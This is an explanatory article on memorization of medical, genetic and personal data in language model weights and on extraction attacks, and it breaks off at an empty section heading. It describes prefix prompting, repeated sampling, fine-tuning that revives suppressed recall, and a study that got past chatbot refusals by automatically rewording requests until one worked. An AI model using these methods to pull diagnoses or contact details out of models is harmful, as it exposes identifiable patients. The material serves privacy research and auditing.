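# Medical and genetic secrets memorized in model weights, and the limits of remediation

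## What makes a secret permanent and how a model comes to hold it

Machine-learning models sometimes memorize pieces of their training data. When that data comes from hospitals, genetic testing companies or the open web, the pieces can include diagnoses, DNA sequences and other facts about identifiable people. How much damage a leak does depends on whether people can replace the leaked information.

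A stolen password is easy to make useless. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for logging in to US government services, requires a service to force a password change whenever there is evidence of a compromise. The thief and anyone who bought the old password still have it after the change. But a password is an arbitrary string that opens an account only because the service keeps a scrambled record to compare it against, so the stolen copies stop working once the service overwrites that record.

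The tie between a person and their DNA is biological, so nobody can break it by overwriting a record. In 2023, a hacker breached the genetic testing company 23andMe by trying logins stolen from other websites. *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users’ genetic data* (2025), published by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, reports that the hacker reached the data of 155,592 UK residents. Depending on the account, that data could include ethnicity, family trees and health reports. Customers could change the reused passwords that had let the hacker in, but one of the people affected told the regulator that the exposed information "cannot be changed or reissued like a password or credit card number".

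### Three kinds of permanence

A permanent secret is personal information that nobody can replace once it gets out. The term covers three situations, each of which leads to a different harm.

Some facts, most plainly a person's genome, can never change. The main harm to fear from exposing a genome is discrimination. An employer or insurer who learns that someone has a high inherited risk of a disease can act on it for the rest of that person's life, whether or not the disease ever appears. The same data can also reveal information about relatives, who may never have taken a test. The ICO listed discrimination, surveillance and financial gain among the likely uses of the 23andMe data.

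A diagnosis in a medical file can go out of date, because people recover from tuberculosis and stop drinking, but the fact that others have read it can't be changed. The harm is exposure, which is complete as soon as someone reads the diagnosis, even if they never act on it. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) chose infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health as their high-risk categories because these diagnoses carry a stigma that a low white blood cell count does not.

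The main harm from a leaked fingerprint is impersonation, not embarrassment, because doors, phones and border gates use fingerprints as proof of identity. A fingerprint is only loosely a secret. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that biometric traits "do not constitute secrets", since anyone can photograph a face or lift a print from a glass, and they allow biometrics only in combination with a physical device that the user holds. After a leak, the owner can no longer rely on the trait to prove their identity.

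The repairs possible after a leak depend on whether the risk is impersonation, discrimination or exposure. Impersonation requires a system that accepts the trait, and its operator can demand a second proof or switch to a replaceable stored version of the trait. Discrimination and exposure require only that someone read the information, so when an HIV diagnosis leaks, there is no operator who can add such a safeguard. Some data carries more than one of these risks. For example, a face photograph can unlock a phone and also show signs of a genetic syndrome.

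### How training puts a record into the weights

A language model is a very large formula whose behavior depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words) and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. The probability that it will generate a longer passage is the product of these steps. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, write it as

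$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $y$ is a passage of $\ell$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the passage before token $t$.

Suppose a training record reads "Anna Berg, 36, tuberculosis". The training program feeds the model everything before the last word and looks up the probability the model assigned to "tuberculosis", say 0.001. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is large when the probability is low. The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. In practice, it averages the steps over all the tokens in a batch of records before changing the weights, then loads the next batch.

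Small gains in the probability of each part of a secret compound quickly because the probabilities multiply. A model with no information about a ten-digit patient number gives each digit a probability of 0.1, so the whole number has one chance in ten billion. If training raises each digit to 0.95, the model will produce the full number about 60% of the time.

The training step for Anna Berg's record changed a great many weights by a very small amount. Those weights also serve grammar and general medicine, and thousands of later steps for other people's records moved them again. The model therefore has no separate entry for her, unlike a hospital database, where a clerk can delete her row. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study models while they train, summarizes supporting experiments in which researchers swapped internal signals between models to find out what produces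 a memorized passage. They could not attribute verbatim memorization to specific weights alone. More than half of the interventions that produced memorized tokens relied only on general language components, which helps to explain why attempts to remove memorized text so often damage the rest of the model.

The same difficulty arises in law. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* describes data protection law as built around records that somebody can locate and erase, and genomic data in a trained model is no longer such a record. Separating memorized content from the rest of a model may still be possible in principle. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* presents a method for identifying and suppressing memorized content, but notes that many fundamental questions about memorization remain open. It is safest to treat the lack of a single location for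 a memorized secret as a fact about ordinary training, which designers might be able to change.

### Where in training the record arrives

Developers train large models in stages, and a patient's record can enter the training data at any of them. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous general corpus, often going over it about once. Continued pretraining starts from the resulting weights and applies the same next-token task to narrower text, such as hospital notes. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, commonly requests paired with the desired answers, and usually goes over them several times.

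The training stage matters partly because a record makes up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set than of a web crawl. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted the same texts, including invented biographies, in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained otherwise identical models on each. For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorized less.

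Memorization also depends on when a text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained six smaller models in which the planted texts appeared only during certain phases. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. Specialized medical data tends to be added late in training and in small datasets, so both effects raise the risk that a model will memorize patients' information. The Hubble experiments covered only pretraining, so applying their results to fine-tuning is plausible but remains an extrapolation.

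### Learning about a disease and memorizing a patient

A model has memorized a training record if its weights store information about that record beyond what the model would have learned from similar records. For example, if a model completes "Anna Berg was diagnosed with" with "tuberculosis", and would not have done so without her record, then its weights hold information about her. Completing "smoking causes" with "cancer" harms nobody's privacy, because the model learned this from thousands of documents and would complete the sentence the same way if the developer deleted any one patient's record and trained it again.

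In a clinical example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because the training data recorded that patient's tuberculosis. The output is the same word in both cases, so nobody can tell from the output alone whether the model inferred the diagnosis from the symptoms or memorized it.

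Learning and memorizing are hard to separate for rare conditions. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites Vitaly Feldman's proof that a model must memorize some training labels to reach near-optimal accuracy. This is plausible for rare cases. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, the model has no similar records to learn from, so learning about the disease is nearly the same as learning about the patient.

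A model can memorize a training record without anyone being able to extract it, which means recovering its content by querying the model or inspecting its weights. Cooper and colleagues show that, for some books, a passage can count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B at a probability as low as $10^{-27}$, because comparable text from outside the training data scores even lower. At that probability, nobody could sample from the model long enough to see the passage appear.

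It is just as easy to mistake a lucky guess for a memory. On Wikipedia articles, Cooper and colleagues found that the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were. It got the unseen endings right because they were predictable. They conclude that a claim of memorization needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have trained on. Claims about memorized diagnoses need the same kind of comparison. High blood pressure is common in 70-year-olds, so a model can correctly attribute it to a patient of that age without having memorized the patient's record.

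Membership inference has a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a given record was in the training data. In the simplest method, the attacker guesses that it was if the model predicts the record with lower loss than it does typical training examples. Researchers first used such attacks on genomic data, according to NIST. Confirming membership can be harmful by itself. For example, if everyone in a training set took part in a study of a rare disease, membership reveals the diagnosis.

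Researchers measure memorization under controlled conditions by planting canaries, artificial records they add to the training data and look for afterwards. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers and kept another 1,000 out of training for comparison. Some of their models gave membership scores above 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the same kind of score reached only 0.544 at predicting which planted values the models would output. An audit that tests only membership can therefore miss the records most likely to be exposed.

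An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. A company gives outsiders this kind of access when it offers its model through a website. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. A company that publishes the weights gives everyone white-box access and has no practical way to revoke it.

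### Why some records stick

Repetition is the strongest known cause of memorization. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on data in which each canary appeared between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the models with the text that had preceded it. LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 16.4% of the canaries that appeared 5 times, 64.4% of those that appeared 10 times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Because each group contained different canaries, they checked the result by planting the same 50 canaries at every repetition level in another model, Gemma-2-2B. Extraction rose from zero at one copy to 36% at 5, 90% at 10 and 98% at 50.

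A medical file can contain ten copies of the same fact, because a chronic illness may be recorded in the notes of every visit. The copies don't have to match word for word for a model to memorize the fact. Wei and colleagues trained models on differently worded versions of each biography, and the models still produced personal details in response to prompts whose phrasing had never appeared in training. When the prompt contained only a name and the biographies had been repeated many times, the larger model recalled details better after training on paraphrases than after training on exact duplicates. A filter that removes only identical passages would miss these paraphrases.

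The number of training passes has a similar effect, since each pass presents every record again. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that models tend to memorize and overfit beyond a certain number of repetitions, and mentions a model whose gains from repeated mathematics data leveled off at around ten passes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports that the number of facts a model can store grows linearly with its size but has a negative exponential relation to the number of passes, so each later pass adds less.

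Larger models also need fewer copies to memorize a passage. On every task, the 8-billion-parameter models of Wei and colleagues memorized after fewer repetitions than their 1-billion-parameter models. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), only the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced certain passages, while the smaller ones wrote fluent but incorrect text on the same theme. But the number of copies needed also varies between models of similar size. Noor and colleagues extracted more than half of the canaries from LLaMA at 10 copies but from Gemma-3 only at 50, though both models had about a billion parameters.

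The effect of unusual content is less clear. In *Quantifying Memorization*, the passages that models of every size had memorized were mostly odd-looking text such as code, or heavily duplicated text such as software licenses, which suggests that unusual text is easier to memorize. But unusual text is not necessarily complex. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) measured complexity by how well a standard compression program could shrink a passage, and found that models memorized simple, compressible passages more readily and from fewer copies. By that measure, a detailed case history, the kind of text whose leak would do the most harm, should be harder to memorize than a list of repeated entries.

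### Records that appear only once

Duan and colleagues therefore concentrated on complex sequences that appear only once in training. They used Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, two models whose developers published the training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They kept sequences that the compression program could shrink by less than a fifth. They gave each checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true ones. They also repeated the analysis without any sequence that shared 30 or more tokens in a row with another training example.

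The models never came close to reproducing the vast majority of sequences. For the minority that persisted, the number of edits separating the model's output from the original rose and fell between checkpoints, rather than drifting upward as it would have if the model had been steadily forgetting. Some sequences were more than 50 edits away from the original at training step 10,000 and fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the next 10,000 steps, although they had not appeared in the data again. Duan and colleagues call these latent memories.

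They suspected that further training acts on such a memory like random noise, sometimes hiding it and sometimes bringing it back. To test this, they added a little random noise to every weight of the earlier checkpoint, repeated this 200 times, and kept the altered model whose output came closest to the original text. This recovered latent sequences, but not sequences that the model had failed to memorize or had not yet been trained on. Drawing 200 samples from the unaltered model at each of four randomness settings did not recover the latent sequences, so a tester with only black-box access could have cleared a model that still held the text.

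A thief usually lacks the original text needed to pick the best of 200 outputs. A hospital checking its own model has the original and can use a test from Duan and colleagues that takes less computation. The test measures the model's loss on the text, which was clearly lower for latent sequences than for sequences the model had not memorized.

Other evidence suggests that memorization from a single exposure is rare. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that many apparent cases are illusions, because either the text had copies that a simple search missed or the model could already complete it before training on it. When the researchers injected new sequences once, a model with 6.9 billion parameters retained at most about 12 tokens, which is much less than a paragraph but enough for a surname and a diagnosis. The two examples that Duan and colleagues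 print are an automated message from a software help channel and a website disclaimer. Both look like boilerplate that exists in many slightly different versions, and a filter for 30 matching tokens would miss versions that differ every few words. *Beyond the Black Box* describes work showing that models can memorize text by combining such near-duplicates.

The Hubble result on early data is also evidence against permanence, since those models lost planted texts that stopped appearing in training. But Wei and colleagues call their tests a lower bound on what a model has memorized, and rates for whole groups of texts could hide a few records that persisted. If a patient's record appeared only once, the model has probably lost it, but its failure to reproduce the record on request is still weak evidence that the weights no longer hold it.

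## How memorized text is extracted from a language model

An attacker who wants a memorized record usually starts with part of it. Suppose a training file contains a line with Anna Berg's name, age and clinic, followed by her phone number. The attacker types everything up to the number (the prefix) and lets the model continue. If the model has memorized the line well enough, it will generate her number. Researchers who test a model this way count a success only if the output matches the true record.

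In most experiments the tester copies the prefix from the training data, which shows what a well-informed attacker could do. Some attackers may already have part of that data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who holds anonymized health records and wants to recover the removed names. The most common version of the test, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 as the prefix and checks whether it reproduces the other 50. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried OpenAI's GPT-2 and recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages, some containing personal details.

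### One query or thousands

A decoding rule picks each next token from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix always produces the same output. Sampling draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so the output varies between attempts.

The decoding rule can determine whether a test reveals a leak. Suppose Anna Berg's number starts with a 3, and the model gives 3 a probability of 0.40 but gives 7 a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding picks 7 every time, so her number never appears. Sampling picks the 3 in 40% of attempts and can then continue to the next digit.

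If one sample returns the whole secret with probability $q$, it fails to do so with probability $1 - q$, and $n$ independent samples all fail with probability $(1 - q)^n$. The chance that the secret appears at least once is therefore

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

For $q = 0.001$, a single sample has one chance in a thousand of revealing the secret. The chance rises to 9.5% after 100 samples, 63% after 1,000, and 90% after about 2,302. The number of samples needed for any target chance $p$ is $n = \ln(1 - p) / \ln(1 - q)$.

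A tester who sends one query and sees nothing has learned very little, because the model could still hold a secret that an attacker would probably extract by scripting many queries. A tester who can read the token probabilities can do better by feeding in the true record and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which gives $q$ without sampling.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, applied this reasoning to personal data. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters for one pass over the Enron emails, a public archive from the bankrupt energy company, and measured how likely an attacker was to extract each of 3,000 email addresses within 10,000 queries. The chance was at least 50% for 213 addresses and at least 99% for 139. A 50% chance over 10,000 queries requires a $q$ of only about 0.00007, so a one-query test would almost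 always miss the weakest of these leaks. Only 5 of 3,000 phone numbers had at least a 50% chance of being extracted.

The type of model also affected extraction. A diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A diffusion model of the same size and with the same training yielded at most 16 addresses at a 50% extraction probability.

All these calculations assume that somebody can recognize the secret when it appears. A developer checking for leaks has the original record, but an attacker has to choose among thousands of plausible outputs. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) measured how hard this is by having GPT-Neo 1.3B write 20 candidate endings for each of 1,000 prefixes, then ranking them with various membership inference scores. The top candidate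 was right only about 51% of the time, and the more elaborate scores did barely better than the probability the model itself gave each ending. The passages came from a benchmark of examples chosen to be fairly easy to extract.

They then tried to filter out the wrong answers. With a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong answers, the best single score kept about 41% of the right ones. A secret with $q = 0.001$ would be harder still, since many wrong answers may be more probable than the right one. The attacker can check a phone number by dialing it, but can't check a diagnosis as easily.

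### Emails, phone numbers and handles

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) made the most direct measurement of how often models reproduce personal details from ordinary web text, in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They searched the Pile, a public training corpus, and confirmed by hand 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They then gave Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and used greedy decoding. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%.

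The largest model got nearly 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses right, but under 5% of the phone numbers. Partial matches were also common. Correct area codes appeared about five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code can be enough to place someone in a city. Subramani and colleagues made one greedy attempt per item, so their test would miss anything that only sampling reveals.

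Extraction rates can be much higher after fine-tuning. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails in which each of 1,000 phone numbers appeared once, then prompted the models with the text before each number. Greedy decoding returned 33.5% of the numbers from Llama-3.2-1B and 44.8% from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%.

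The single-copy figures are surprisingly high compared with the canary experiments of Noor and colleagues, where Gemma-2-2B reproduced none of the canaries that appeared once in its training data. But real office phone numbers are easier to guess than invented ones, because colleagues' numbers often differ only in the last few digits. The Enron archive has also been public for so long that the models may have been trained on it earlier. The 33.5% therefore includes any numbers that Llama could have produced before the fine-tuning.

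An attacker doesn't have to prompt a model in the language of the original record. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that preceded Twitter handles, email addresses and phone numbers, and translated them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the translations were probably not in the models' training data.

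The prompts still extracted memorized text after translation. Llama 3.2 3B produced 548 correct handles from the English prompts and 501 from the Italian ones, or 91.4% as many. The best results for translated prompts were 69.2% of the English count for emails and 28.6% for phone numbers. Models trained mainly on English did much worse with translated prompts, producing at most 16.7% of the English count for emails.

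Paraphrasing the prompts reduced extraction more than translating them did. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the prompts in English, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and emails, and paraphrasing in another language cut this to about a tenth. A close translation keeps the names and the order of the facts, which a free paraphrase may not. If a handle is built from its owner's name, a model can infer it from the name in any language, so some of the matches may be guesses rather than memorized text.

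### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Feeding a prefix to a commercial chatbot usually fails to extract the text that follows, even if the underlying model has memorized it. The developer has trained the chatbot to answer messages, so it tends to respond to a fragment instead of completing it. It may also refuse to reproduce protected text, and separate filters may check its inputs and outputs. Outsiders often can't calculate $q$ because they can't see token probabilities.

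Ahmed and colleagues tested whether these barriers prevent the extraction of books. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and, if that worked, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers automatically varied the request until one version worked. This applies repeated sampling to the safeguard, which can refuse almost every time and still fail once in several thousand attempts.

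Researchers gave four language models only the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the book's text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter.

Harry Potter was an extreme case. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, and the researchers mainly picked books that an earlier study had found to be highly memorized. A famous novel also exists in many copies online, unlike a patient's file. The companies have since released newer models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the experiment does show that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text doesn't mean the text is missing from its weights.

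### How fine-tuning can revive recall

An attacker can also extract memorized text by fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant makes it less likely to reproduce training data, but further fine-tuning can partly undo that effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service. The altered model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorized in its earlier training.

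Customers often fine-tune models, so anyone who certifies a model as safe after testing only the released version hasn't tested the versions customers make from it.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes the boldest claims about this effect. It fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on others, using detailed plot summaries of short excerpts as prompts and generating 100 outputs for each. It then measured the share of a book's words that fell inside runs of at least five words matching the outputs. For GPT-4o on *Life of Pi*, that share rose from 4.9% before fine-tuning to 52.5% after, and for some other books it reached 85–90%.

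Cooper, who also worked on the study of commercial chatbots, accepts that fine-tuning can make a model reproduce text it memorized earlier, and that the longest verbatim runs, some hundreds of words long, are real extraction. But he objects to the coverage figures. Five-word runs such as "two cups on the table" are common in English. The summaries given to the model also included the characters, the events in order, and sometimes exact phrases. The researchers removed overlaps of five or more consecutive words between prompt and output, but a model can reassemble a sentence from words scattered around the summary. They also generated 100 outputs per excerpt, so they were looking for matches in about 100 times as much text as each book contains.

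The researchers didn't run the same procedure on books published after the models' training, a test that would have shown how much coverage arises without memorization. In a control, they fine-tuned on synthetic stories and described the outcome as "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o still "covered" 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

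Cooper is right that the percentages can't show how much of a book a model has memorized, and they shouldn't be applied to medical records. But the long runs are enough to show that fine-tuning a model on one text can bring back another.

### When a match proves memorization

To avoid false alarms, researchers usually count only long matches as memorized text. Cooper gives the field's standard as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a coincidental match becomes less likely with every added word. This standard works well for novels, but it would exclude almost every personal detail that a patient might worry about, because phone numbers, email addresses and diagnoses are shorter than that.

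Szep and colleagues showed how misleading short matches can be. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital to write follow-up plans. Patients' and doctors' names appeared only in the input text, never in the plans the models were learning to write. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and counted correct completions, first with greedy decoding and then with 32 samples per prefix.

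| Model | Greedy, before fine-tuning | Greedy, after | 32 samples, before | 32 samples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 1 | 82 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 6 | 164 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 8 | 478 | 226 |

Sampling from the fine-tuned 1B model produced 70 matches that greedy decoding missed, but these may not be leaks, because the same model produced 82 such matches before it had seen any of the hospital's private records. Those 82 must have come from guessing, perhaps because many names are common or because the name already appeared elsewhere in the prefix.

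Fine-tuning made the 1B model assign much higher probability to the true names. When the researchers also supplied the first letter of the name, its greedy matches rose from 25 to 91, although both totals covered only 15 different names. So there was some memorization, but the raw number of matches is a bad measure of it.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that most reported leaks of personal data are guesses of this kind. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each secret already appeared in the prompt, using the longest string of characters the two shared. A prompt that mentions Anna Berg, for example, already contains most of anna.berg@gmail.com.

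The largest model completed 527 email addresses correctly, about 1% of those tested. On average, 90% of a correctly completed address overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% for addresses it got wrong. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with little overlap, correct completions fell to almost zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or another extension that differed by one or two digits.

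This seriously challenges results like the 13.6% for Pythia, which came without a comparison on unseen addresses. It doesn't overturn them, because the models and training data were different, and Luo and colleagues did not study fine-tuning or attackers who have the weights. Their filter also discards some memorized addresses along with the guesses, because a model can memorize an address that happens to resemble its owner's name.

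Whether a model memorized a detail or inferred it affects what a developer can do about a leak. If the model memorized Anna Berg's email address, removing her record might help. If it inferred the address from her name, it would produce the same address without her record, and the weights contain nothing about her to remove.

Cooper and colleagues turn their comparison with unseen text into a formal test, which can tell the two apart without throwing out the easy cases. Similar records from outside the training data serve as controls. To check a hospital's model, the controls could be patients of the same wards who arrived after training ended. The tester calculates the probability that the model gives each true answer, then asks how many controls score at least as high as the record in question. With $N$ controls, the result is

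$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If none of 999 controls scores as high as Anna Berg's record, $\hat{p}$ is 1/1000. A tester who calls a record memorized only when $\hat{p}$ is that low will be wrong about at most one in a thousand unseen records on average. If an answer is easy to guess from the prompt, the controls will score high too, so the record needs a higher score to count as memorized. The guarantee holds only if the controls resemble the record and were absent from training. Such controls are hard to find for a patient with a rare disease.

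Longer matches are still better evidence of memorization. On the Wikipedia articles, predictability could account for about a quarter of OLMo 2 32B's ten-token matches, but 50-token endings gave a false-positive rate of only 0.04%. The model completed fewer of the 50-token endings from its training data, 0.74% compared with 7.54% for ten tokens, but nearly all of those longer matches indicate memorization. Short secrets can also be identified as memorized, but only if the model gives them much higher probabilities. Under a strict limit on false positives, a ten-token ending needed a probability above 0.95, while less than one in 100,000 was enough for a 50-token ending.

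Passing this comparison shows only that a model has memorized the text. Cooper and colleagues propose to call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 queries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word.

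Both numbers matter to a patient. The smaller one measures what an attacker can extract from the model today with a particular kind of prompt. The rest of the memorized text is still in the weights, and a better prompt or fine-tuning can make a passage probable enough to extract. A model may also have memorized text when the comparison finds none, because the test limits false positives but not how much memorized text it misses.

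## What has been recovered from models trained on patient records

Most extraction experiments use emails, web pages or novels. Clinical notes are more repetitive than any of these, use a lot of standard wording, and each concern a single named person.

In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues made the first attempt to recover patients' names and conditions from a language model trained on hospital notes. They had BERT, an early model, fill in blanked-out words and ran other simple probes, but extracted no meaningful information about patients. BERT fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it, so an attacker can't type the start of a record and have the model complete it. Newer models write whole notes, and Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues recovered far more from one of them in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026).

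### Extraction from appointment details

The researchers, mostly at Stanford and MIT, continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with about nine billion parameters, on 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients of 192 small American family practices. The notes still identified the patients, and the researchers trained the model on the full set three times.

They then prompted the model about individual patients, with six levels of attacker knowledge. At the lowest, the attacker knows what an acquaintance might: age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children. The second level adds the patient's name, and the third adds part of the medication list. The fourth consists of the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice location from the latest appointment. Billing staff, relatives or anyone who sees a confirmation email might have these details. The last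 two add parts of the note, first the reason for the visit and then the doctor's account of the complaint.

The model generated one note per prompt by greedy decoding. Ronaghi and colleagues looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched the patient's own training notes. They also checked whether the output disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. GPT-5 classified the outputs first, but it often labeled a symptom as a diagnosis. A human reviewer overturned 82% of its positive labels on outputs that contained only symptoms.

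A correct diagnosis could still be a guess from the patient's age and sex, so for each diagnosis the researchers assembled 400 patients in four groups of 100: with and without the diagnosis, inside and outside the training data. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They removed from the prompts any drugs that would reveal the diagnosis, and excluded patients whose note excerpts mentioned it. The patients outside the training data served as controls, to show how well the model could guess.

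They measured recovery by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For patients in the training data, the results for three of the diagnoses were:

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
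|---|---|---|---|
| Public demographics | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Demographics and name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Demographics, name and some medications | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Appointment details and reason for visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| All of that and the account of the complaint | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Public demographics gave results close to chance, averaging 0.53 over the six diagnoses. Appointment details raised the average to 0.74. With those details, 95.9% of the outputs contained at least one passage copied from a note, and those outputs drew on an average of 2.81 different notes. An attacker who knows about one visit can therefore obtain text from other visits.

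The comparison with patients outside the training data confirms that this was memorization. At the three lowest levels, being in the training data raised the average AUROC by no more than 0.024. With appointment details, it raised the average by 0.223, the AUROC for abortion by 0.29, and the AUROC for HIV by 0.32. The HIV comparison is a little less reliable because the proportions of men and women differed between the HIV-positive patients inside and outside the training data.

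Depression diagnoses were hard to recover from the model, probably because depression was so common. Nearly half of the patients in the training data had it, compared with only 1% who had HIV, so the model often mentioned depression whether or not the patient had it.

### How many patients the model exposed

These AUROC figures count only the outputs that mentioned the diagnosis and stated whether the patient had it. For HIV, that was 62 of 200 patients. When the outcome is a plain yes or no, AUROC is the average of two rates:

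$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes}}{\text{all with the diagnosis}} + \frac{\text{correct no}}{\text{all without it}}\right)$$

About 49 of the 62 patients had HIV. The published figures fit 31 correct disclosures among those 49 and no false ones among the other 13, since the average of 31/49 and 13/13 is 0.82. The group of 200 contained roughly 90 HIV-positive patients, so a single attempt exposed about a third of them. The same calculation for abortion gives 58 of about 100. Repeated sampling might expose more.

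The near-perfect precision in this test may not hold for an attacker who tries names at random. The model gave no false HIV diagnoses for HIV-negative patients in the training group, but there were only about 110 of them, so the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. Almost half the patients in the test had HIV, compared with 1% in the full training set. At that error rate, false diagnoses would outnumber correct disclosures among patients like those in the full set. The test's precision is a better guide for an attacker who already suspects a particular person.

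### What limits the result

Much of the copied text was harmless. With appointment details as the prompt, 36% of the memorized tokens came from templates, such as section headings or a line stating that the patient has no chest pain. Of the memorized passages, 45% appeared in the notes of more than one patient, and about 5% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000. The 95.9% figure therefore includes many outputs that matched at least partly on boilerplate. The diagnosis results don't have this problem because they are based on what the note disclosed about the patient and on the matched outsiders.

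Several choices made leakage more likely than in an ordinary project. Ronaghi and colleagues wanted an upper bound on the harm, so they trained only on records of patients with at least one of the sensitive diagnoses. They kept the names and dates that hospitals usually remove before training, although such de-identification is imperfect. They also tested the model before any assistant training. That training might make the model less likely to recite notes, or more responsive to requests for private facts.

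The third pass over the notes probably also made the leakage worse. The model's loss on notes from patients outside its training data was lowest after the first pass, at 0.409, then rose to 0.420 after the second and 0.447 after the third. A developer who kept the best-performing version would have stopped after one pass, but the leakage results are for the model after three.

The prompts for each level of knowledge also differed in format. For the three lowest levels, the researchers listed the facts and added the words "patient note:". The prompt with appointment details followed the layout of the training text, because the real notes opened with those details. This closer match may explain some of the jump between the medication list and the appointment details. An attacker would also have to know or guess the layout, which is easy for anyone who has seen a note from the same software.

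### How copied notes repeat a secret

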